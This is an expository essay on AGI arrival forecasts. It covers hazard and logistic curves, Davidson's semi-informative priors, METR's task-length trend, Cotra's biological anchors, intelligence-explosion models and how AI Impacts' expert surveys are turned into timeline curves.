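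The participant who objected that a probability cannot grow exponentially forever suggested that the growing quantity might instead be (dP/dt)/P, the growth rate of the cumulative probability P. That ratio can't keep rising either, because P would then pass 100% even sooner than under ordinary exponential growth. On a logistic curve the ratio equals (1 − P)/s, so it falls throughout. The hazard, which divides dP/dt by 1 − P instead of P, can keep rising.

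### Equal chance per unit or per doubling

Whether growing inputs produce a growing hazard depends on how the chance of AGI is spread over those inputs. Suppose the total computing power spent on AI doubles every year. If each unit of computing power carries the same chance of producing AGI, the hazard also doubles every year, because each year adds twice as many units as the year before. If each doubling carries the same chance instead, the hazard is constant, because each year contains one doubling. The same exponential trend can thus support either Turchin's curve or the constant-hazard curve.

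Figures from Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy show how far apart these assumptions are. He counts doublings of computing power from what $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹, and the largest training run, for the language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. Together, these amount to about 59 doublings. His assumptions for 2036 imply a run 2,200 times as large as GPT-3's (another 11 doublings) if spending reaches $100 million, or 2.2 million times as large (another 21) if it reaches $100 billion.

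Under the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, the odds of success equal the new input divided by the input so far. Counting doublings gives a 16% or 26% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Counting units of computing power gives odds of at least 2,200 to 1 that it arrives by then (our arithmetic). Hardly anyone would have accepted those odds in 2020. They follow from assuming that each unit has an equal chance of success while knowing almost nothing about how much computing power AGI needs. Anyone who believes in an equal chance per unit must therefore also have some idea of how much is needed.

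#### Diminishing returns

Many assumptions fall between these two. For example, the accumulated hazard could grow in proportion to the total input raised to a power b. If b is 1, every unit of input adds the same amount to the accumulated hazard, but if b is one half, quadrupling the total input only doubles the accumulated hazard. If the input grows exponentially at rate g, the hazard grows at rate b·g, so when b is one half, an input that doubles every year produces a hazard that doubles every two years. Diminishing returns, meaning b below 1, therefore slow the hazard's growth, but the hazard becomes constant only as b approaches zero.

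Davidson considers another intermediate case, in which extra researchers bring diminishing returns within each year, but the effect resets the next year. The chance of AGI in a given year is then proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. If that number grows exponentially, the chance rises by the same amount each year. He finds the results plausible but sees no good theoretical reason for the model.

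#### Ideas that get harder to find

Davidson's preferred trial, a 1% increase in total research, makes the hazard constant when research grows exponentially and the chance per trial is known. He derives it from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L·A^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if the exponent φ is positive, and make new ideas harder to find if it is negative.

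For φ below 1, solving the equation gives A = k·R^m, where R is the total number of researcher-years so far, k is a constant and m = 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in total research therefore raises the level of technology by about m%. The value of m is 2 if φ is 0.5 and one half if φ is −1, in which case doubling the level of technology takes four times as much total research. Davidson supports a φ below 1 with studies of twentieth-century research in which the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

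This evidence doesn't settle the argument with Turchin, because it only concerns how research leads to technology. To get from technology to AGI, Davidson also needs to assume that each 1% increase in A carries the same chance of AGI. Under that assumption, ideas getting harder to find makes the hazard lower but still constant over time. If each equal absolute increase in A carried the same chance instead, the hazard would grow at m times the growth rate of research. Harder ideas would then slow the hazard's growth, by half if φ is −1, but wouldn't stop it (our arithmetic).

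Davidson acknowledges that his further assumption isn't trivial. He defends it partly by saying that impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress, but this is only an impression. His wide uncertainty about what AGI requires is a stronger reason for the assumption, though a forecaster who uses the evidence his method excludes may be able to reduce that uncertainty.

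### Where a logistic curve of belief could come from

A logistic curve often describes something that spreads until it runs out of room, such as an infection in a town. A forecaster's probability doesn't spread this way, and one participant in the forum thread asked what model could make it grow exponentially. One version of Davidson's formulas does produce a logistic curve, although he rejects that version.

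Let each researcher-year be a trial with the same unknown chance of success. With a first-trial probability of 1/N and one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the first n trials is n/(N + n − 1). The odds are therefore n/(N − 1), which is proportional to total research. If total research grows exponentially at rate g, so do the odds, and the chance of AGI by a given time follows exactly a logistic curve. The curve has a width of 1/g, and its median is the time when total research reaches N − 1 researcher-years.

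This also explains why the hazard levels off. More research each year raises it, while each failure lowers it by providing evidence that the chance per researcher-year is low. Early on, there are few failures to learn from, so the growth in research has the larger effect. Later the two effects cancel, and the hazard settles at g. The table shows the four combinations when inputs grow exponentially (our derivation).

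| | Chance is known | Chance is unknown, with one virtual success |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for each unit of input | Exponentially rising hazard | Logistic curve |
| Equal for each doubling of input | Constant hazard | Falling hazard and heavy tail |

Turchin's "very steep logistic curve" therefore has a possible mechanism, and its steepness depends on the growth rate. A logistic curve always rises from 10% to 90% during an 81-fold increase in the input. If research grows tenfold a decade, that rise takes 19 years. Davidson's preferred source shows peer-reviewed AI papers growing by 11.4% a year over two decades, and at that rate it takes 41 years. If the input is computing power that doubles every 3.5 months, it takes less than two years (our arithmetic). The curve is very steep only if computing power is the input that matters and it keeps growing that fast. Even then, the forecaster has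 to be 80% sure that the computing power needed for AGI lies within an 81-fold range.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, argues that it makes no sense to give a "first trial" a definite probability. In the logistic version, the first trial no longer matters. The forecaster instead has to estimate how much research would make AGI 50% likely, which is difficult but is at least a question about AI.

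#### Davidson's objections

Davidson rejects the model of equal chances per researcher-year because it concentrates probability around a particular time, and he sees no reason to think AGI much more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70. This objection is strong if growth is fast but fairly weak if it is gradual. With growth of 11.4% a year, the probability density 20 years before or after the median is still over a third of its peak. With Turchin's tenfold growth a decade, it is about 4% of the peak (our arithmetic).

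His other reason is that, in this model, 1,000 or even a million years of exponentially growing effort without AGI would leave the next year's chance of AGI unchanged. But no research field could grow for that long. Starting from a 2017 estimate of 200,000 researchers, growth of 11.4% a year would require about 10 billion researchers within a century (our arithmetic). Once the number of researchers stops growing, each year adds a smaller share to the total effort so far, and the hazard in the same model falls.

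Davidson also points out a weakness in all his models of research effort. They treat the number of researchers purely as an input, although people may be joining the field because it is making progress. If so, rapid growth in the field is evidence that AGI is closer, evidence that these models leave out.

### Uncertainty about the growth rate

The critic in the forum thread raised a more practical objection to the forecast of a 99% chance of AGI by 2040. Even if the hazard is growing exponentially, nobody knows how fast, so the forecast should be a mixture of curves with widely different growth rates.

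Two curves both give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. On one, the hazard doubles every 1.8 years, as in the forum forecast. On the other, it grows by 11.4% a year, in line with AI papers, and doubles every 6.4 years. We calculated the following probabilities for a forecaster who gives the two curves equal weight.

| Year | Fast growth | Slow growth | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
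| 2035 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 2040 | 99% | 27% | 63% |
| 2050 | over 99.9% | 60% | 80% |
| 2060 | over 99.9% | 93% | 97% |

The mixture reaches 50% in 2037, only two years after the fast curve, but it doesn't reach 90% until about 2055. Unlike the hazard of either component, its hazard climbs to about 14% a year in 2037, falls to about 4% by 2042 and then rises again. Under the fast curve, AGI has almost certainly arrived by 2042, so if it hasn't, a forecaster has to conclude that the slow curve was right.

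If the coefficient, the chance of AGI per unit of input, is ten times smaller than expected, the whole curve moves later by 3.3 doublings. By our arithmetic, that is 6.6 years if the input doubles every two years, or just under a year if it doubles every 3.5 months. An error in the growth rate stretches the curve instead, so later dates are off by more.

Years without AGI can greatly reduce the weight given to a model that predicts early arrival. In one test, Davidson gave equal weight to a rule based on calendar years and an optimistic rule based on computing power. Updating on the absence of AGI by 2020 cut the computing rule's weight from 50% to 23% and the combined probability of AGI by 2036 from 13% to 8.3%. He gives a more extreme case in the forum discussion *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. Someone who starts with 80% on Laplace's rule and 20% on AGI being impossible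 should, by 2020, give 92% to impossibility and 1.6% to AGI by 2036. If they lower the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/100, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises to 6.3%, because the long wait is less surprising under the less optimistic rule, which therefore keeps more of its weight.

The components of a mixture can also describe different routes to AGI. One contributor to the discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* expects a bump in probability over the next two decades if ordinary progress in deep learning is enough. They expect no bump if AGI needs a major scientific breakthrough, since the breakthrough could just as well have happened yesterday. This view combines a rising hazard for the deep learning route with a nearly constant hazard for the breakthrough route. If deep learning proved insufficient, the yearly chance of AGI would fall back towards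 that of the breakthrough route.

### Other curves with a rising hazard

A hazard can rise even if inputs don't grow. The Erlang distribution, one of several listed in the forum thread, gives the time until a fixed number of random events have happened. If AGI required three discoveries in sequence, each with a constant hazard of 10% a year, its hazard would start at zero and climb towards 10% a year. The hazard also starts at zero in Davidson's models with several required achievements. The gamma distribution, which the research group AI Impacts has used for its surveys, extends the Erlang distribution to fractional numbers of events.

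The same contributor calls the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, a good first guess, but considers its tails too small at both ends. The suggested replacement is the log-logistic distribution, which has heavier tails. Under it, the odds that AGI has arrived grow as a power of the elapsed time. If the power is 3, doubling the elapsed time multiplies the odds by eight. On an ordinary logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year, so they eventually exceed any power of time. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule is the log-logistic curve with a power of 1, for which the hazard falls from the start. With a power above 1, the hazard rises first and falls later, which would suit a field whose resources grow quickly at first and then more slowly.

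The contributor also guesses that a forecast built from separate causes, such as hardware, economics and algorithms, would beat a simple formula by only 1 to 2 bits on a logarithmic score. Each bit means giving twice as much probability to what actually happens, so the forecast built from causes would give it two to four times as much as the formula.

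## From capability trends to arrival dates

The curves so far describe the chance of AGI directly. Many forecasters instead use a threshold model, which assumes that AGI arrives when something measurable, such as computing power or the length of task that an AI system can complete, reaches a required level. They extend the trend, estimate the required level and find the date when the trend reaches it. The shape of the resulting probability curve depends on how unsure they are about the trend and the level.

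If a quantity doubles every d months and has to grow from its present level L₀ to a required level L*, the wait is

T = d × log₂(L*/L₀).

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. If the required level is twice as high as expected, AGI arrives only one doubling time, or d months, later, but if each doubling takes twice as long as expected, the whole wait doubles.

### METR's task-length trend

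The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new systems, lists each system's 50% time horizon, the length of task it should complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. (This curve relates success to task length, so it is not a timeline curve.)

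A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having even odds on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time has shortened from about seven months to about three since 2024. The table shows how long it would take to get from 16 hours, about the longest horizon METR can measure, to three possible requirements. We calculated these figures for both doubling times and for an intermediate one of four months.

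| Required task length | Doublings from 16 hours | 3 months each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | 21 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 8.6 | 26 months | 34 months | 60 months |

Counting from May 2026, AI would reach the 2,000-hour mark in September 2028 if the doubling time is four months and in June 2030 if it is seven. This 21-month gap is as large as the gap between the lowest and highest requirements at a four-month doubling time, even though those requirements differ by a factor of 36.

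Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend and forecast task lengths of several months by mid-2028. If task length doubles every three months, it would grow from 16 hours in May 2026 to about 5,200 hours by then, or more than two and a half working years. If it doubles every four months, it would reach about 1,200 hours, or seven working months (our arithmetic). Their forecast would therefore hold even if the trend slowed somewhat.

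### How uncertainty turns a date into a curve

Suppose first that the forecaster is certain of the pace but not of the requirement. The best guess is seven doublings, with a bell-shaped uncertainty around it and a standard deviation of two doublings. This gives about a two-thirds chance that the required task length is between 500 and 8,000 hours. By month t the trend has completed t/d doublings, so the probability that it has reached the requirement is

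F(t) = Φ((t/d − 7)/2),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell-shaped (normal) distribution. F is S-shaped and symmetric about its median, and it looks much like a logistic curve. It would be exactly logistic if the uncertainty about the number of doublings followed a logistic distribution instead.

Other beliefs about the requirement give the cumulative curve other shapes. If the requirement is equally likely to fall within any doubling between a lower and an upper limit, the curve rises in a straight line between the dates when the trend reaches those limits.

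Uncertainty about the pace adds a tail of later arrival dates. In the last row of the table below, the forecaster gives 40% to a doubling time of four months, 40% to seven months and 20% to 24 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law (our arithmetic).

| Doubling time | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 18 months | 28 months | 38 months |
| 7 months | 31 months | 49 months | 67 months |
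| 24 months | 106 months | 168 months | 230 months |
| Mixture of the three | 22 months | 41 months | 168 months |

The mixture's median is 19 months after its 10% quantile, but its 90% quantile is more than ten years after the median. A logistic curve is symmetric, so it cannot represent this forecast.

The tail is even heavier if the forecaster cannot rule out growth rates arbitrarily close to zero. The wait is the number of doublings needed divided by the growth rate, so it exceeds t only if the growth rate is below the number of doublings divided by t. When t is large, doubling t halves this range of growth rates, and so halves the probability that AGI has not arrived by time t. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule has the same kind of tail.

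### How far the task-length trend can be trusted

On 8 May 2026, METR added a warning that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite", along with its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the first system to reach that range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis from October, still ends its series with that system. The extrapolation therefore starts where measurement becomes unreliable. If the true horizon was already 32 hours in May, every date in the earlier table should be one doubling time earlier.

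Measuring longer tasks takes a lot of skilled labor. Typically about four people attempt each of METR's 228 tasks, and for 29% of the tasks METR relied on an expert's time instead, often because too few people succeeded. Four attempts at a 2,000-hour task would take 8,000 hours. Replacing the task set is a smaller problem. When METR (2026) switched to its current set in January, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

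Nguyen and Fithian also question whether each doubling is an equal step. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to do it. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of this relationship, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises roughly linearly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model was also better than the usual one at predicting results it had not been fitted to.

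They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But a small gain in ability could move a system through the easy range quickly, so a doubling time estimated partly from that range may be too short for longer horizons. The straight line above 30 minutes is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows whether it continues to 2,000 hours.

The larger gap is between METR's tasks and the work AGI must do. The tasks are self-contained, with clear success criteria, and METR likens its human baseline to a new hire who knows little about the project. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Since AGI must handle nearly all cognitive work, its date depends on the fields where AI is weakest. A field where the horizon is a hundredth of that in software is 6.6 doublings behind,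 which adds 27 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 47 months if it doubles every seven (our arithmetic).

Requiring higher reliability also delays the projected date. METR finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% success, so requiring 80% instead of 50% should add a roughly fixed number of doubling times. METR has not measured a 99% horizon. Doing so would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

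### Cotra's biological anchors and other early models

Before task-length data existed, the best-known threshold model used computing power. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI by comparing the training with processes in nature. A review by the research institute Epoch AI, covering forecasts up to about 2022, explains the model.

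Some anchors are based on the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, or that evolution performed to produce the brain. Others start from the number of parameters in the brain or the genome. For anchors based on model size, Cotra also varied the "effective horizon", roughly how much thinking the model must do each time it runs. The estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor.

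On the supply side, Cotra projected how fast algorithms would become more efficient and hardware cheaper, and how much more developers would spend. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of her weighted estimates that developers could afford by that year. The full range of her estimates spans 93 doublings, which would take 46 years to cross even if effective computing power doubled every six months (our arithmetic).

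Epoch lists her results as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. By our calculation, the average hazard falls from 2.8% a year between 2030 and 2050 to 1.8% a year between 2050 and 2100. A mixture of anchors can produce this fall, because once developers have passed the anchors that require less compute without success, the ones that require more become more likely.

Two years later, Cotra moved her median to 2040 and her probability by 2050 to 60%. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and become more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough. She used the same model, so the 12-year shift came from changing its inputs. Sarma and colleagues note that no one has independently validated the field's influential models.

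Epoch's review includes three other models that can be understood as thresholds on different quantities:

- The insights-based model estimates what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made and assumes that they make new ones at a constant rate. It gives AGI a 15% chance by 2100 and puts the median after the year 3000. At a constant rate, the total number of insights since 1945 takes until about 2100 to double, so a heavy-tailed guess about the number required turns into a wait of many centuries.
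- The model of whole brain emulation (simulating a human brain in detail) has four requirements: hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives only when the last of these is ready. If each had an independent 80% chance of being ready by some date, the chance that all four were would be 41% (our arithmetic). The requirements probably depend on one another, which would raise that figure.
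- The phase-transition model counts doublings of the world economy until its next great change in growth, and then estimates the chance that AI causes it.

Epoch's staff gave half their weight to Cotra's model and 28% to Davidson's, with the rest spread over these three. The weighted average had a 10% quantile of 2032, a median of 2089 and a 90% quantile of 3022. The models based on general historical patterns account for most of the late tail. Epoch warns that the results depend strongly on the weights and even more on the method of combining them. It also filled in missing figures by fitting gamma curves, so some late quantiles partly reflect its choice of curve.

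### When each doubling comes faster than the last

An exponential trend assumes that every doubling takes the same time. This would change if AI systems did AI research themselves, because better systems would make further progress faster. Chan and colleagues model this with a version of Jones's equation from the previous section:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much adding labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

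Their central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, make each doubling take 76% as long as the one before. If the initial doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. Taken literally, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 19 months. Chan and colleagues consider this impossible, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

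The speed-up makes the required level less important. Raising the requirement beyond nine doublings, by any amount, moves the date by less than two months, so the forecast depends mostly on when the feedback begins. Even a mild speed-up noticeably changes the task-length example. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, AI gets from 16 to 2,000 hours in 21 months instead of 28. Raising the requirement to 6,000 hours then adds three months instead of six (our arithmetic).

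The evidence that r is above 1 is suggestive but weak. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on hardware. Long training runs, tasks that are hard to automate and shortages of computing power for experiments could slow the feedback.

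Full automation has not happened yet either. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development work on its own, with only broad human oversight, up from 1% in March. A forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion has to estimate when this share will approach 100%. In its February progress report, METR (2026) mentions one researcher's model of how long it will take until AI does nearly all AI research and development. The model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

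### A few large advances or many small ones

Chan and colleagues' equation gives one date for each set of inputs, as if progress were smooth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead models progress as separate advances that arrive at random. Each advance multiplies A by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one shrinks as A grows. The table gives the time from full automation until A becomes infinite, for advances of different sizes. Every row has the same initial average pace and the same returns to research.

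| Size of each advance | Average time | 5–95% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | practically none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

With many small advances, short and long waits cancel out. With tenfold advances, the initial wait averages 15 of the 25 months, so the forecast depends heavily on one random event. Each wait has a constant hazard, which allows early arrival but also produces a long late tail. As advances get larger, the curve approaches the constant-hazard curve of the random-insight model, and as they get smaller, it approaches the single date given by the smooth trend.

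Getting closer to AGI doesn't make the forecast of its arrival more precise in relative terms. If each advance is a doubling, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. These ratios still hold when doublings take a week, even for a forecaster who knows all the inputs.

Nobody knows r, and Li and colleagues show that this uncertainty contributes more to the late tail than the randomness of individual advances does. They use an illustrative distribution for r, based on one of the three historical ranges, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait in the smooth model is 17 months, but the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. Including the cases where r is 1 or less, the cumulative probability reaches 63% after five years and 69% after ten, then levels off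 at 74% (our arithmetic).

Li and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts of AI development, and the size of an advance has no direct counterpart in real data. In one extension of the model, any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents A from ever becoming infinite. Growth would still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay, for example, the number of doublings completed would itself double about every six months.

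### What happens if the trend levels off

A capability that follows a logistic path may level off below what AGI requires, and early data give little information about its ceiling. When the capability has reached a share x of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate is 1 − x times the early rate. At a tenth of the ceiling, that rate has fallen by only 10%, which is hard to detect in noisy data.

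The following table assumes that task lengths originally doubled every four months and have now reached 16 hours (our arithmetic).

| Ceiling | Current doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 28 months |
| 16,000 hours | 4.0 months | 29 months |
| 2,500 hours | 4.0 months | 37 months |
| 160 hours | 4.4 months | never |

METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data. When only the early part of the curve is visible, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also says it has seen no sign of slowing.

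In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disagreed. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading systems released up to November 2025 and concluded that growth passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 appeared two months after that date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing close to it has a ceiling below about 4.6 hours (our arithmetic). Three months after the preprint appeared, METR's estimates had reached about 16 hours, so this simple curve has already failed.

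This is partly because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, which gives the few most recent systems nearly all the influence. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of 10% counts equally for an early system and a late one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the fit only on the data they used to make it. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

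Their other model, which is harder to dismiss, treats capability as the product of two logistic curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason step by step. One technology can keep growth going while the other levels off. They prove that a product of several such curves, spaced evenly in time, starts out exponential and grows more slowly as each technology matures, until the last one flattens, so the exponential trend lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep coming. They estimate that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. METR cannot yet test the second date well, because its task set does not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

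The possibility of a ceiling changes the top of a timeline curve much more than its middle. The earlier forecast with a four-month doubling time had a median of 28 months. Adding a 20% chance that progress stops short of the requirement moves the median only to about 30 months, but the curve then levels off at 80% and so has no 90% quantile (our arithmetic). A forecaster who expects another route to AGI would let the curve keep rising slowly.

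### Why the yearly odds might peak around 2030

Even without a ceiling on capability, the trend could slow because its inputs grow more slowly. Much of the recent growth in computing power has come from larger budgets, which cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. By Davidson's figures, if the largest training budget tripled every year from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020, it would reach his upper limit of $100 billion around 2029 and about $2.7 trillion three years later. He assumes that falling computation prices add only 0.4 doublings of computing power a year.

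Computing power would therefore double about twice a year until the budget stopped growing, and then once every 2.4 years. If each doubling carried a 5% chance of producing AGI, the hazard would drop from 10% to about 2% a year. If the forecast started in 2027 and the budget stopped growing at the end of 2029, AGI would have a 26% chance of arriving in those three years and a 14% chance in the following ten. The median arrival date would still be around 2049 (our arithmetic). So the most likely years for arrival can come two decades before the median.

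Better software weakens this argument. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months, or about 2.7 doublings a year. With these included, the combined rate would fall by only about a third when budgets stopped growing. But software may not keep improving that fast. Some improvements work well only in very large training runs, and researchers need computing power to test new ones. Chan and colleagues also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028, although data generated by AI systems may fill some of the gap. The peak is therefore plausible, but its sharpness depends mainly on whether software progress can continue without rapid growth in computing power.

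### Deliberate pauses

The extrapolations above also assume that nobody deliberately slows progress. In a threshold model, a pause that stops the trend completely delays every later date by the length of the pause. If a 12-month pause begins a year from now, the cumulative probability in the forecast with a median of 28 months stays at about 2% during the pause, and the median moves to 40 months. If the pause has only a 25% chance, the overall median moves by less than three months, to about 31, and the 90% quantile moves from 38 to 44 months (our arithmetic). The delay is shorter if the pause covers only some developers, or if research continues while large training runs stop.

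Slowing research without stopping it can have a larger effect when AI is improving itself. In the smooth version of Li and colleagues' model, permanently moving half of the automated workforce to other tasks, such as safety research, makes the time to an explosion 2.6 times as long, increasing it from about 17 months to 44 (our arithmetic). If the diverted share keeps rising, reaching 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable, growth becomes only exponential.

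## How expert answers are turned into a curve

Survey organisers ask AI researchers directly when they expect AGI, rather than modelling its arrival. Each respondent gives only three points on a timeline curve, so the organisers fit a formula to each person's answers to fill in the rest, then combine the fitted curves into one. The longest-running series of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. AI Impacts did not publish the latest results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

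### Who answers

For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. Grace, who leads the survey, reports in *FAQ*, a defence of its methods, that around 20,000 people were invited and 15% responded. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because they disliked the questions.

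Grace found one imbalance that affects timelines. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a fully representative sample would probably give slightly earlier dates.

Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, reports that the 2024 wave received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts kept 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

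A large sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but it does not make that opinion more accurate. Grace and colleagues caution that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey randomly assigns each respondent to one of two wordings. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents estimate how many years until the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they estimate the chance that the milestone will have been reached by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Someone with a settled curve in mind would give points on the same curve in either version.

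The answers differ a great deal. Adamczewski gives the example of when machines will be able to do a retail salesperson's job. When one group was asked for the year with a 50% chance, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. If the other group, which was asked for the chance by a given year, had held the same views, about 85% of them would have put the chance by 2043 at 50% or more. Instead, their median answer was exactly 50%. Their median for 2073 was 90%, but more than 85% of the first group also named an earlier year than that for a 90% chance.

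Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date for HLMI is 34 years away with the fixed-years wording and 17 years away with the fixed-probabilities wording. The effect also appears in the median answers before fitting, which Adamczewski lists for the 2023 wave.

| Event | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
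| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Because the assignment is random, the wording must cause most of the difference. Respondents may take the numbers in a question as hints about which answers are reasonable, but the survey wasn't designed to test this. Adamczewski notes that a purist would call expert opinion unstable or undefined instead of saying that experts disagree.

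AI Impacts combines both groups in its published results. The HLMI median of 2047, then 24 years away, falls between the very different answers of two groups of similar people.

### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL has appeared in every wave. The table's medians come from Grace and colleagues for the first three waves and from Portfolio for 2024.

| Wave | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
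|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is already present in the raw answers, so curve fitting doesn't create it. In 2023, respondents who were asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

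The HLMI question's instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption cannot explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts either. Among respondents asked for probabilities, the median chance was 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50. If both groups had the same event in mind and only the instruction differed, the chance of FAOL would be at least 50% multiplied by the chance that science continues undisturbed. For that to be as low as 10%, respondents would have to put the chance of major disruption at 80% or more (our arithmetic), which seems implausible.

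The questions that come before the FAOL question may matter more. Besides giving dates for particular jobs, respondents had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and give a date for that too, which draws attention to the hardest cases. The HLMI question also covers the hardest tasks, but its respondents weren't asked to think of one.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi asks whether researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it idle for generations. Taken literally, the answers are even stranger, because FAOL doesn't require anyone to use the machines. But different respondents received the two questions, so the contradiction is between groups rather than within any one person's answers.

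Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance during their time in it and extending that rate of progress. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for FAOL. This gives the earlier date some support, but only for single areas, since machines could not do everything until the last area reached human level.

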